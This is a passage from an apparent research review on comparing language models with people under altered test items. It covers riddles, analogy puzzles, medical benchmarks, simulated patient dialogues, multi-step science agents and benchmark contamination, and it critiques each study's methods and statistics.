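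Content also affects how people judge arguments. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easier to accept than the same argument about dogs. People who know a rule don't always apply it, either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) point out in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people sometimes call 798 odd although they can explain what makes a number even.

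### Riddles without a trick

*PHANTOM RECALL* and studies of unpuzzles found that models often give the old answer to an altered puzzle. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave altered riddles to both models and people. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

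Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with extended reasoning off. One hundred adults at Princeton University each answered three riddles and three altered riddles, with no time limit. Both groups briefly explained their answers. The scores below count any answer the researchers considered logically valid, including some they had not intended.

| Who answered | Right on riddles (%) | Right on altered riddles (%) |
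|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, while people did better. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People made most of their errors on the real riddles, and 57.6% of those errors came from taking the question literally. In the rest, they evidently looked for a trick but found the wrong one. However, the researchers themselves classed the answers to five of the 30 real riddles as literal, so not all of the literal errors came from taking the wrong approach. One of the five asks what looks and acts like a cat but is not a cat, and the answer is a kitten.

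The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve the altered version. Gemini reproduced as many riddles as Claude and solved 86% of the altered versions.

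The comparison between people and models is uneven because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. The people therefore had no remembered answer to help them with the originals or mislead them on the altered versions. Researchers could make the test fairer by teaching some participants the original riddles a week beforehand and checking whether they then gave the original answers to the altered versions.

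Some altered questions are also unclear. For one that asks when Christmas ends, the only accepted answer is 25 December, although a traditional answer is early January. The researchers also consider a broader objection, that it is sensible to expect a trick because most questions worded like riddles have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question has a trick.

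### Small changes in everyday scenarios

Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models made similar mistakes. They wrote 433 questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table instead, so it should get colder. They gave 142 people 55 questions each online in January 2025 and later tested 46 models.

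People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 92% when an action changed an object's state and 79% when it did not. In a further set of questions, 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, while fewer than 1% said so about stew. The strongest models made fewer mistakes than people on the main questions, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 90% and GPT-5.2 scoring 87%.

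To check that people were not just guessing, the researchers repeated questions with a second group of either 70 or 49 people (the paper gives both figures). The odds of a wrong answer on the repeat were 3.84 times as high if the person had been wrong the first time. The paper describes repeating only questions that people had got wrong, but calculating this ratio also requires repeating some that they had got right, so the description is probably incomplete.

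A ratio of 3.84 rules out pure guessing but leaves room for a lot of inconsistency. If people erred on 20% of repeats after a right answer, the odds would be 0.25, and after a wrong answer they would be

0.25 × 3.84 = 0.96,

which is an error rate of 49%. About half of the mistakes would then disappear on a second attempt.

Repeated errors also don't show that people reasoned badly. Someone may assume each time that the stove matters because the question mentions it, just as a model may assume that small kiwis matter. The participants' written justifications for their repeated answers could help identify such cases.

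Some errors may come from the answer key. In one of the paper's published examples, a box is east of Ali, Ali turns around, and the listed answer is that the box is now west, although turning around does not move the box. In another, Milwaukee is south of Mark and Mark goes west, which puts him northwest of the city, but the listed answer is northeast. If the scoring used these answers, it would have marked correct responses as wrong, making people and models seem to share mistakes they had not made.

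Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded to irrelevant details, such as whether Ali was near a painting or a mountain, while others responded to relations that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that tracked irrelevant details made a model's answers less like people's, more so than switching off the other group or randomly chosen heads.

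The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The experiment is good evidence about what makes the models' answers resemble people's, but weaker evidence about people, because two systems can make the same errors in different ways and these models learned from text that people wrote. The researchers acknowledge that they could not directly examine how people reason, and that people can also reflect and notice their errors.

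### Choosing among right answers

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared people and newer models on puzzles with three to eight correct answers each. They gave 270 such puzzles to 521 people and ran each puzzle 100 times on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They analysed only correct answers, so any difference between people and models is in which correct answers they gave.

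They measured the variety of answers with normalised entropy. If a share pᵢ of the answers is solution i, and there are n solutions, this is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.

This measure of variety is 0 when everyone picks the same solution and 1 when all solutions are equally popular. People averaged 0.82, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. The human figure combines the answers of many people, while each model figure comes from repeated runs of one model, so the comparison does not show that a single person's answers are more varied than a model's.

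Highlighting some cells of a puzzle, or showing it as a mirror image, changed the models' choices more than people's, though the right answers stayed the same. Solving another puzzle just beforehand influenced people more than the models. A test of accuracy would miss these effects because only right answers were counted.

### Letter strings in altered alphabets

The longest-running dispute about human comparisons concerns letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored university students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

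In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that the tests could not establish such an ability. They gave GPT-3 puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, and it did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 participants and three GPT models. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle.

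On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabet changed, while the models' fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On the most complex puzzles, people scored 26% and GPT-4 about 20%, and neither score changed much with the alphabet. People and models therefore differed mainly on puzzles that people find easy.

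Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets also required counting. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet to solve such a puzzle, and that language models are known to count badly. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it typically used to look up letter positions without being told to.

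Whether a puzzle requires counting depends on the size of the step. One shuffled alphabet contains the runs "b f z t n" and "p d i c s". If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c becomes p d i s. Lewis and Mitchell point out that solving this takes only finding c and reading the next letter. They had also asked the models for the next letter directly, and GPT-4 always got it right, including for letters that had moved. The counting explanation is stronger for those of Hodel and West's puzzles that skipped a letter. GPT-4 with code failed nine out of ten puzzles of one two-step type, and used code to measure the step only in the one it solved.

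Letting GPT-4 use code also changed more than its ability to count. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, but allowed it to explain itself when it did. It then usually wrote out its reasoning step by step, which might alone account for some of the gain. The code condition had only 120 puzzles, of which GPT-4 solved 70, so the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points between GPT-4 and people. Printing each letter's position beside it, while still asking for only the answer, would test the counting explanation more directly.

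Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits in which the solver fills in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. Counting cannot explain this drop, and GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. Format may still have mattered, because a model can solve a grid with the blank at the end by continuing the text.

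Lewis and Mitchell's evidence supports the narrower claim that these GPT models were brittle when they had to answer immediately. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find many of the same patterns with more help, so its failures do not prove that it was unable to draw analogies. A version of Lewis and Mitchell's article, *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in GPT models* (2025), limits the claim to GPT models.

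Neither side tested reasoning models, so the exchange provides little evidence about current systems. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes an analogy test on which Claude 3 matched people but GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. On the detective cases in *Watson & Holmes* (2026), GPT-5 scored 2.10 and the best human player scored 1.80. These scores are evidence of strong reasoning on unedited problems, but they do not show how GPT-5 would respond to a shuffled alphabet.

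### Performance and competence

In a 2020 article on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone used the distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A person who knows how to multiply may still get a long calculation wrong when tired. A system can also perform well without the competence, as Hans did.

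The letter-string dispute is partly about where to draw this line. Webb and colleagues treat counting as an obstacle that hides GPT-4's competence at analogy. Lewis and Mitchell think understanding "next letter" in a new order is part of that competence. Studdiford and Lupyan raise a similar question about people. If researchers attribute human errors to lapses of attention, they can't treat the same errors in a model as proof that it does not reason.

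A claim that a failed test hides real competence needs its own evidence, because otherwise the claim could excuse any failure. The tester has to name the obstacle, remove it and check that performance improves more than it does when the same amount of help is given elsewhere. In the car-wash experiments, for example, stating the hidden requirement helped some models much more than adding an irrelevant detail of similar length. This suggests that those models could use the requirement but had not inferred it.

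### What a fair comparison needs

The studies above did not always give people and models the same conditions.

| Condition | A difference in these studies | A fairer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lewis and Mitchell gave people fuller instructions than the models received in the main test | Use the same wording for both, then the best wording for each |
| Practice | Their participants first solved an example and saw its solution | Give both the same examples, or none |
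| Time | Fascendini and colleagues gave people unlimited time but switched off the models' extended reasoning | Test both with quick answers and with time to think |
| Tools | Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 a way to run code, but not people | Give both equivalent aids, such as numbered alphabets |
| Motivation | Lewis and Mitchell paid for each right answer in a test with stories, but a fixed fee for letter strings | Reward people for accuracy and check their attention |

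Not all of these differences favoured people. Lewis and Mitchell had also tried giving the models instructions like the ones people received, including an example, and kept the prompt that gave the models their best scores. But practice can matter a good deal. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small models largely solved next-letter puzzles in the normal alphabet after seeing two examples.

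The same model could also look weaker or stronger depending on which people take the test. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simplest original puzzles than the students in the 2023 study. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave letter strings to both children and adults, which provides more than one human standard. Reports should include the spread of human scores and describe the participants.

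### Resembling people and being reliable

A model can reason much as people do without being reliable enough for a task. In Studdiford and Lupyan's results, Gemma-4-12b's pattern of answers was the closest to people's, but it was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and resembled people less, because it avoided many of their mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore the better choice for answering such questions, though a psychologist looking for a model of human thought might prefer Gemma.

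Matching people is also the wrong standard when a task needs fewer errors than people make unaided. Organisations often have one person check another's work, which helps most when the two make different mistakes. If nine people each independently have a 20% chance of error on a question with two possible answers, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. With nine runs of a model that has the same error rate but repeats its mistakes in every run, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. People share mistakes too, as the stew question shows, so a tester should measure how much mistakes overlap both between people and between model runs.

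Human intuition about difficulty may not help predict where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues used people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning as rough measures of difficulty. People took longest on arithmetic puzzles, but all three models produced their shortest reasoning on those puzzles and their longest on mazes.

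## Tests in medicine, scientific work and multi-step tasks

Most of the tests described so far use puzzles and school exercises, where mistakes do no harm. Researchers have also made the same kinds of edit to medical and scientific tasks, and there is reason to expect different results. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) notes that models with high scores on medical licensing exams have done less well in simulated practice and when advising on actual emergency-room visits.

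### Ethics cases with one fact changed

In a well-known case from medical ethics, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the doctor must decide whether to overrule them. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues changed the case so that the parents had already consented. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system that took part, many of the commercial models tested still recommended overriding the refusal. The researchers also altered an old riddle in which a surgeon says of an injured boy, "he's my son", and turns out to be his mother. Their version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

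These edits change the correct answer, as in the unpuzzles, and the errors again fit the original story. Advice to overrule parents who have agreed could be harmful, for instance if a hospital took a cooperative family to court. A tester would still have to read the replies closely, because advice on what to do if the parents change their minds is sensible but could be mistaken for the same error. The terms "some" and "many" models don't give an error rate, so the examples show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

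### Removing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical benchmark. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers" and did not change the question itself. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions and wrote out their reasoning.

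All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 63 right answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had drops of 18, 23 and 25, but the article's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which model.

The larger drops are far too big to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1's is borderline. The exact paired test gives p = 0.03 if the model lost 6 correct answers and gained none, but p = 0.07 if it lost 7 and gained 1. The published confidence intervals look wrong. All twelve of their limits are multiples of 1/74, but with 68 questions they should be multiples of 1/68, so they may come from an earlier, larger set of questions.

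Removing the right option changes the task, though Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, which a solver can find by comparing the options. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis a 70% chance and the runner-up 20%. Once the right option is gone, the runner-up is the most likely diagnosis on the list. To reject it, the model has to think of the missing diagnosis itself or decide that 20% is too low. Someone who reasoned well about the original question, and recognised the right answer when it was listed, could still fail at this.

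This difficulty seems to arise in practice. The clinician who checked the 100 questions removed 32, presumably because another option was still defensible in many of them, and a second clinician might have removed more.

The test also can't distinguish poor reasoning from a tendency to avoid "None of the other answers". That option was correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%, and a model that never chose it would have scored zero. Replacing a *wrong* answer with this option would provide a control, and the tester could then calculate the model's selectivity, as in the car-wash study. Asking the question without options would also help. If a model gives the missing diagnosis when there are no options, but picks the next-best answer from the list, its problem is the format rather than medical knowledge. Giving both versions to medical students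 would show how much harder the format is for people.

The results therefore show that high MedQA scores depend partly on having the correct answer listed among the options. This matters for clinical use, because real cases don't come with a list of possible answers, but it doesn't establish that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

### Patients who withhold and invent

In a consultation, the doctor has to ask for facts that the patient may not supply. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had five models play the doctor while Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient from a script. The doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to give a diagnosis. A separate model judged whether the diagnosis was right. The test paired each of 85 cases with a cooperative patient and 16 kinds of difficult patient, for a total of 7,225 conversations across the five models.

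The scripts varied five aspects of the patient's behaviour, each at two levels of severity. With cooperative patients, the five models were right 78.8% of the time on average. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Milder version | Change | Stronger version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Understanding of the illness | Partial | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
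| Consistency | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Fabrication | −22.4 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |

Fabrication was the only behaviour that lowered accuracy significantly for all five models. Varying the severity of the behaviour mattered, because a test with only occasional contradictions would have made inconsistent patients seem like a minor problem.

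The results with vague and incoherent patients also help check the baseline for bias. Luo and colleagues dropped 22 cases that no model solved with a cooperative patient. If they reused the conversations from this selection as the baseline, regression to the mean would tend to lower every later score. Scores with vague and incoherent patients did not fall, so any such bias is probably small.

The researchers conclude that false information is more damaging than missing information. That holds for fabrication, but denial, which they also class as false information, lowered accuracy about as much as withholding did. Fabricating patients also disclosed less. The share of key facts that the doctor learned fell by 6 percentage points with them and by about 8 with withholding patients. If an 8-point fall in that share lowers accuracy by about 10 points, a 6-point fall would lower it by about 7,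 which is a third of the drop under fabrication. A judge model had flagged no unintended behaviour in a sample of 100 conversations, but it evidently didn't count the fabricating patients' lower disclosure.

Luo and colleagues also combined behaviours in pairs. If two behaviours do their damage independently, the expected accuracy with both is

accuracy with A × accuracy with B / accuracy with neither.

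For fabrication and incoherence, this gives 56.5 × 81.2 / 78.8 ≈ 58%. The models scored 41%, even though incoherence alone had not lowered their scores. They scored lower than expected on all three pairs that included fabrication, and about as expected on the three that didn't.

In one case, for example, the patient has harmless positional vertigo, in which moving the head brings on brief dizziness. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only fabricated or only withheld information. When the patient did both, four of the five neither corrected the exaggerated length of the attack nor uncovered its link to head movement, so they diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Qwen 3.5 Plus got it right by asking whether the attack had started when the patient rolled over in bed. It then carried out a positional test, and the simulated patient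 supplied a positive result, although the benchmark is supposed to exclude physical examinations.

It is doubtful whether fabrication always preserves the right answer. In another case, the patient is having a dangerous reaction to the drug haloperidol, with fever, rigidity and confusion, and invents a headache and a painful neck. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis, which fits the symptoms they had heard. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medication, learned about the haloperidol and made the right diagnosis. The right diagnosis could therefore be reached in that case, but Luo and colleagues do not establish this for every case. Experienced doctors could read each transcript and give the diagnosis it best supports. Where they would have made the same wrong diagnosis as the model, the fault lies in the model's questions or in the lack of any examination, and its reasoning from the evidence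 may have been sound.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop in any condition, 54.1 points when patients both fabricated and denied, but this is poor evidence that it is especially easy to mislead. It scored 36.5% in that condition, and the other four models scored between 35% and 40%. Because the models ended with nearly equal scores, the one with the highest starting score was bound to drop the most.

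### Finished work with a wrong result

Scientific work adds another difficulty, because each result feeds into the next. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* using agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, sometimes with other software tools. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, did each task in its original form and with 13 kinds of disturbance, such as a false premise, altered data or pressure from a supposed authority. The researchers ran each condition three times.

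The researchers used two main measures. *Task accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the final answer matches the original one and the method is valid. *Task progression* is the share of turns, from the first disturbed one to the last, in which the agent completes the current step and produces what the next step needs. The researchers averaged progression within each task and then across tasks. When the disturbance was altered data or faulty statistics, accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model, while progression fell by only 0.9 to 3.8 points.

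An agent can complete every step of a task and still get the wrong answer. For example, an agent has to record a metal sample's mass and volume, calculate the density and identify the metal. With 54 g and 20 cm³, the density is 2.7 g/cm³ and the metal is aluminium. If the mass wrongly appears as 158 g, the agent calculates a density of 7.9 g/cm³ and reports iron. Its progression is 100% because it completed all three steps, but its accuracy is zero. Checking only that each step produced an output would not reveal the error.

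Part of the gap between accuracy and progression comes from how the two measures are calculated. One bad turn out of eight lowers a task's progression by 12.5 points and can lower its accuracy by 100. Reasoning validity, a third measure in the study, is a fairer comparison for progression because both are averages over turns. It records whether each intermediate result is correct and properly supported. Across all four kinds of disturbance to evidence, accuracy fell by 21.7 points, reasoning validity by 6.2 and progression by 1.2. The agents did keep going after their reasoning had failed, but the gap is 5 points when progression is compared with reasoning validity, rather than the 20.5 points found with accuracy.

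High progression isn't always good, either. An agent that stopped to say that 158 g looked wrong might lose points for not advancing, although a laboratory would want it to stop. Also, only the original answer still counted as correct. If an earlier turn had given the mass as 54 g, the agent could notice the conflict and recover. But if nothing in the task pointed to the true mass, "iron" would be the right conclusion from the data, and the agent couldn't work out that the expected answer was "aluminium". Lyu and colleagues intended the altered data to be detectable, for example because a value was implausibly large or small. Reporting how often agents questioned the data would show more directly whether they detected the changes.

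A one-question test cannot reveal when failures appear in a longer task. After data were altered, 58% of failures appeared only two or more turns later, when the agent used the affected value. Across all the disturbances, 83% of the errors that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared were still present at the end. The design may encourage these errors to persist, because a planning model had written the turns in advance and the next instruction arrived whether or not the last answer was right. Many instructions also guide the agent. In one turn of a published chemistry task, the agent is told to work out which side chains a reagent can attack before applying it. An agent that planned its own work might get lost more often, or might go back and check.

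More accurate models were not always more robust. On undisturbed tasks GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%, but with a false premise their scores fell to 65.4% and 73.5%. This reversed the two models' ranking, unlike Gemini's large drop in the consultations. Claude Opus 5 had the smallest losses in three of the four groups of disturbance. It also marked the answers, though it was not told which model had written them, and two human experts marked them as well.

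### An old operation tied to an irrelevant word

Some agents store examples of past work to use on new tasks. This can help, but the agent may also carry over a habit that doesn't suit the new task. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this false memory in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*. In their experiments, the memory was a handful of solved examples placed in the prompt before a new question, and the main model was Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small. An agent that selects and revises its own memories may behave differently.

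In one test, the stored problems all mentioned Tuesday and required the model to add two amounts and double the total. The new question kept the wording about Tuesday but told the model to give only the total, 61, without doubling it. The model recognised that 61 was correct but doubled it anyway and answered 122. This is good evidence that the stored examples influenced the model, because the old operation would produce exactly that wrong answer.

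Tran and colleagues also ran the opposite kind of test, which keeps the operation and removes the cue. A model that has learned the right method should be unaffected. In one test, the stored examples said "per dozen" and the new question said "for each dozen". The model correctly reached 10, then multiplied by 12 and answered 120. For the Tuesday problem, the two kinds of test would combine as follows.

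| | Doubling is right | Doubling is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" appears | The stored examples | Cue kept, operation changed |
| "Tuesday" is absent | Cue removed, operation kept | Neither kept |

The last cell is the control for this explanation. Every stored example doubled the total, so the model may have copied the operation regardless of the day mentioned in the question. If it also doubles when the question says "Thursday" and asks only for a total, "Tuesday" is not the cause. The word is the cue if the model doubles much more often with "Tuesday". The instruction to set the doubling aside could also cause the doubling, since it mentions the operation the model should avoid.

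Another result partly addresses that second doubt. Given up to 8 stored examples, the model correctly answered 50 to one question of this type. Given 12 or more, it doubled the total and answered 100. The question was the same each time, so its wording alone cannot explain the error. The result also means that retrieving more examples can make an agent more prone to this kind of error.

The researchers' main aim was to detect such failures before the model answers. They measured its internal activity, h, for the new question q′ and for stored questions qᵢ, each time leaving qᵢ out of the memory M, and averaged the difference over the n stored questions:

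Δ = (1/n) Σ [h(M without qᵢ, then q′) − h(M without qᵢ, then qᵢ)].

They then checked whether this change pointed towards the new operation or stayed with the old one. On arithmetic problems that kept the cue, their score ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 69% for the best alternative method. With Mistral-7B, another small model, their score did so only 62% of the time.

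Tran and colleagues argue that false memory lies in the model's internal beliefs and that answers alone cannot reveal it. As evidence, they report that the model was often just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. However, they used the answers and the operations in them to decide which arithmetic cases were failures. The method therefore predicts wrong answers fairly well, but the experiments do not show a false belief separate from those answers. The failure rates mean little outside the study, because the researchers added phrases to some questions to provoke the error.

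### What longer tasks add and what they cost

A short puzzle can show that a model overlooks a changed fact, but not that the mistake surfaces three steps later, that two harmless-looking problems are harmful together, or that one good question would have corrected the error. A hospital or laboratory would need to know about these kinds of failure, and they are the best reason for testing longer tasks.

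Testers have less control in a conversation than when they change one word in Mara's problem and keep everything else the same. The model's next question depends on the last answer, so the two versions soon differ in many ways that nobody chose, some of which would have arisen anyway. Lyu and colleagues date a failure from the first turn at which the disturbed run goes wrong compared with the undisturbed one, but two undisturbed runs can also diverge. They ran each task three times, so they could apply the same definition to pairs of undisturbed runs and count how many "failures" appear without a disturbance. Luo and colleagues held each conversation only once, so some of the failures they found are probably ordinary variation. Among cases that a model had solved with a cooperative patient and with each behaviour separately, 35–44% failed when fabrication was part of a pair, and 11–16% failed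 with the other pairs.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five patient behaviours, each with three levels including the cooperative one, make 3⁵ = 243 kinds of patient, of which Luo and colleagues tested 17. With 85 cases and five models, testing all 243 would take over 100,000 conversations. But if a tester adds tools, memory and extra turns all at once and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tester cannot tell which of them caused the drop or whether it took all three.

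A compromise is to save a run just before the altered step and continue it many times from there, half with the original information and half with the altered version. Both halves share the same history, tools and memory, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the edit. Repeating this at several points in the task shows where an error does the most damage. Complete runs are still necessary, because a run that starts late gives the agent no chance to check the data at an earlier step, as it might normally do. Only trials with actual users can show how people would behave where these tests use simulated patients or scripted laboratory tasks.

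## What happens when models are trained on such tests

Once a test is public, later models may train on its questions or close imitations. A new model that passes may have stopped relying on the spurious cue, or it may only have learned to answer the kind of questions the test contains. Its score would be the same either way. Experiments in which researchers control the training data help distinguish these explanations.

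### Training on edited pairs

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes an early attempt to train models not to rely on spurious cues. People made small edits to the sentence pairs used in natural language inference so that the correct label changed. Researchers call the originals and edits together counterfactually augmented data.

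The edits made it much harder to predict the answer from the second sentence alone. A small neural network that saw only that sentence, and so could not compare the two, still scored 69% on the standard test. After training on the augmented data, it scored 44%. The table shows how a model that saw both sentences scored after training on different data.

| Training examples | Originals (%) | First sentence edited (%) | Second sentence edited (%) |
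|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with the first sentence edited | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with the second sentence edited | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300: the originals and both kinds of edit | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |

In a training set of 8,300 examples, including edited ones raised accuracy by 20 points on test examples with an edited first sentence and by 3.5 points on those with an edited second sentence, but lowered it by 4.3 points on the originals. But training only on examples with an edited first sentence gave worse results on those with an edited second sentence than training on half as many originals.

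Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied this problem by sorting the edits into kinds, such as insertions, word replacements and negations. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one kind at a time, then tested it on new examples of the same kind and of other kinds. Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary examples. On negations, however, the model trained on insertions reached only 55.0%, while the one trained on ordinary examples reached 69.3%.

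A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x be a feature that the edit leaves alone. The edit reverses the label but not the feature, so the average product of the two over the original and its edited version is

½ × [x × y + x × (−y)] = 0.

When edits change the label but leave a feature the same, the feature appears unrelated to the label, and the model learns to ignore it. This is the intended effect for spurious cues, but the same happens to useful evidence that nobody edited. If every edit changes "eating" to "drinking", the model may learn to check the verb and overlook a change from "two children" to "three children".

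When Joshi and He used more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different inference benchmark rose. The edits also made words such as "not" an even stronger cue for contradiction, because they increased the share of contradictions among sentences containing those words. On examples where a negated sentence was not a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the augmented data and 63.3% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the experiment shows why robustness training needs to be tested on kinds of edit that it did not include.

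### Near-copies of test questions

Training data can also contain test questions in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. "Tomas has 9 coins and finds 2 purses of 5 coins. How many coins does he have?" would be a semantic duplicate of Mara's problem, though the two share few words.

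The researchers searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the text from its first stage of training and all the data from later stages. A program picked out the training examples most similar in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were duplicates. The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. Standard filters look mainly for shared wording, and the best one the researchers tried removed only 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

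Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, but the CodeForces figure could be too high. In a sample checked by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs. But if one unrelated pair in 200 passed both checks, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would still have a 39% chance of appearing contaminated. The judge also missed some duplicates, which would lower the figure. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates.

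To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took three benchmarks, including MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles), and split each in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the questions in one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original questions from both halves.

| Benchmark | Added training data | Half used for training (%) | Other half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
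|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalisation" to mean a gain that extends to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR fits this description best. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Training on other material that resembled the MuSR questions without duplicating them made little difference.

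However, the related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, where guessing gives 24%. Its reasoning could have improved without visibly affecting that score. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, and Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's puzzles. For MBPP, by contrast, semantic duplicates raised the score on the related benchmark by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself, so the model may have learned something useful about programming.

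Another experiment used less contamination, meant to match the level found in Olmo's data. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell.

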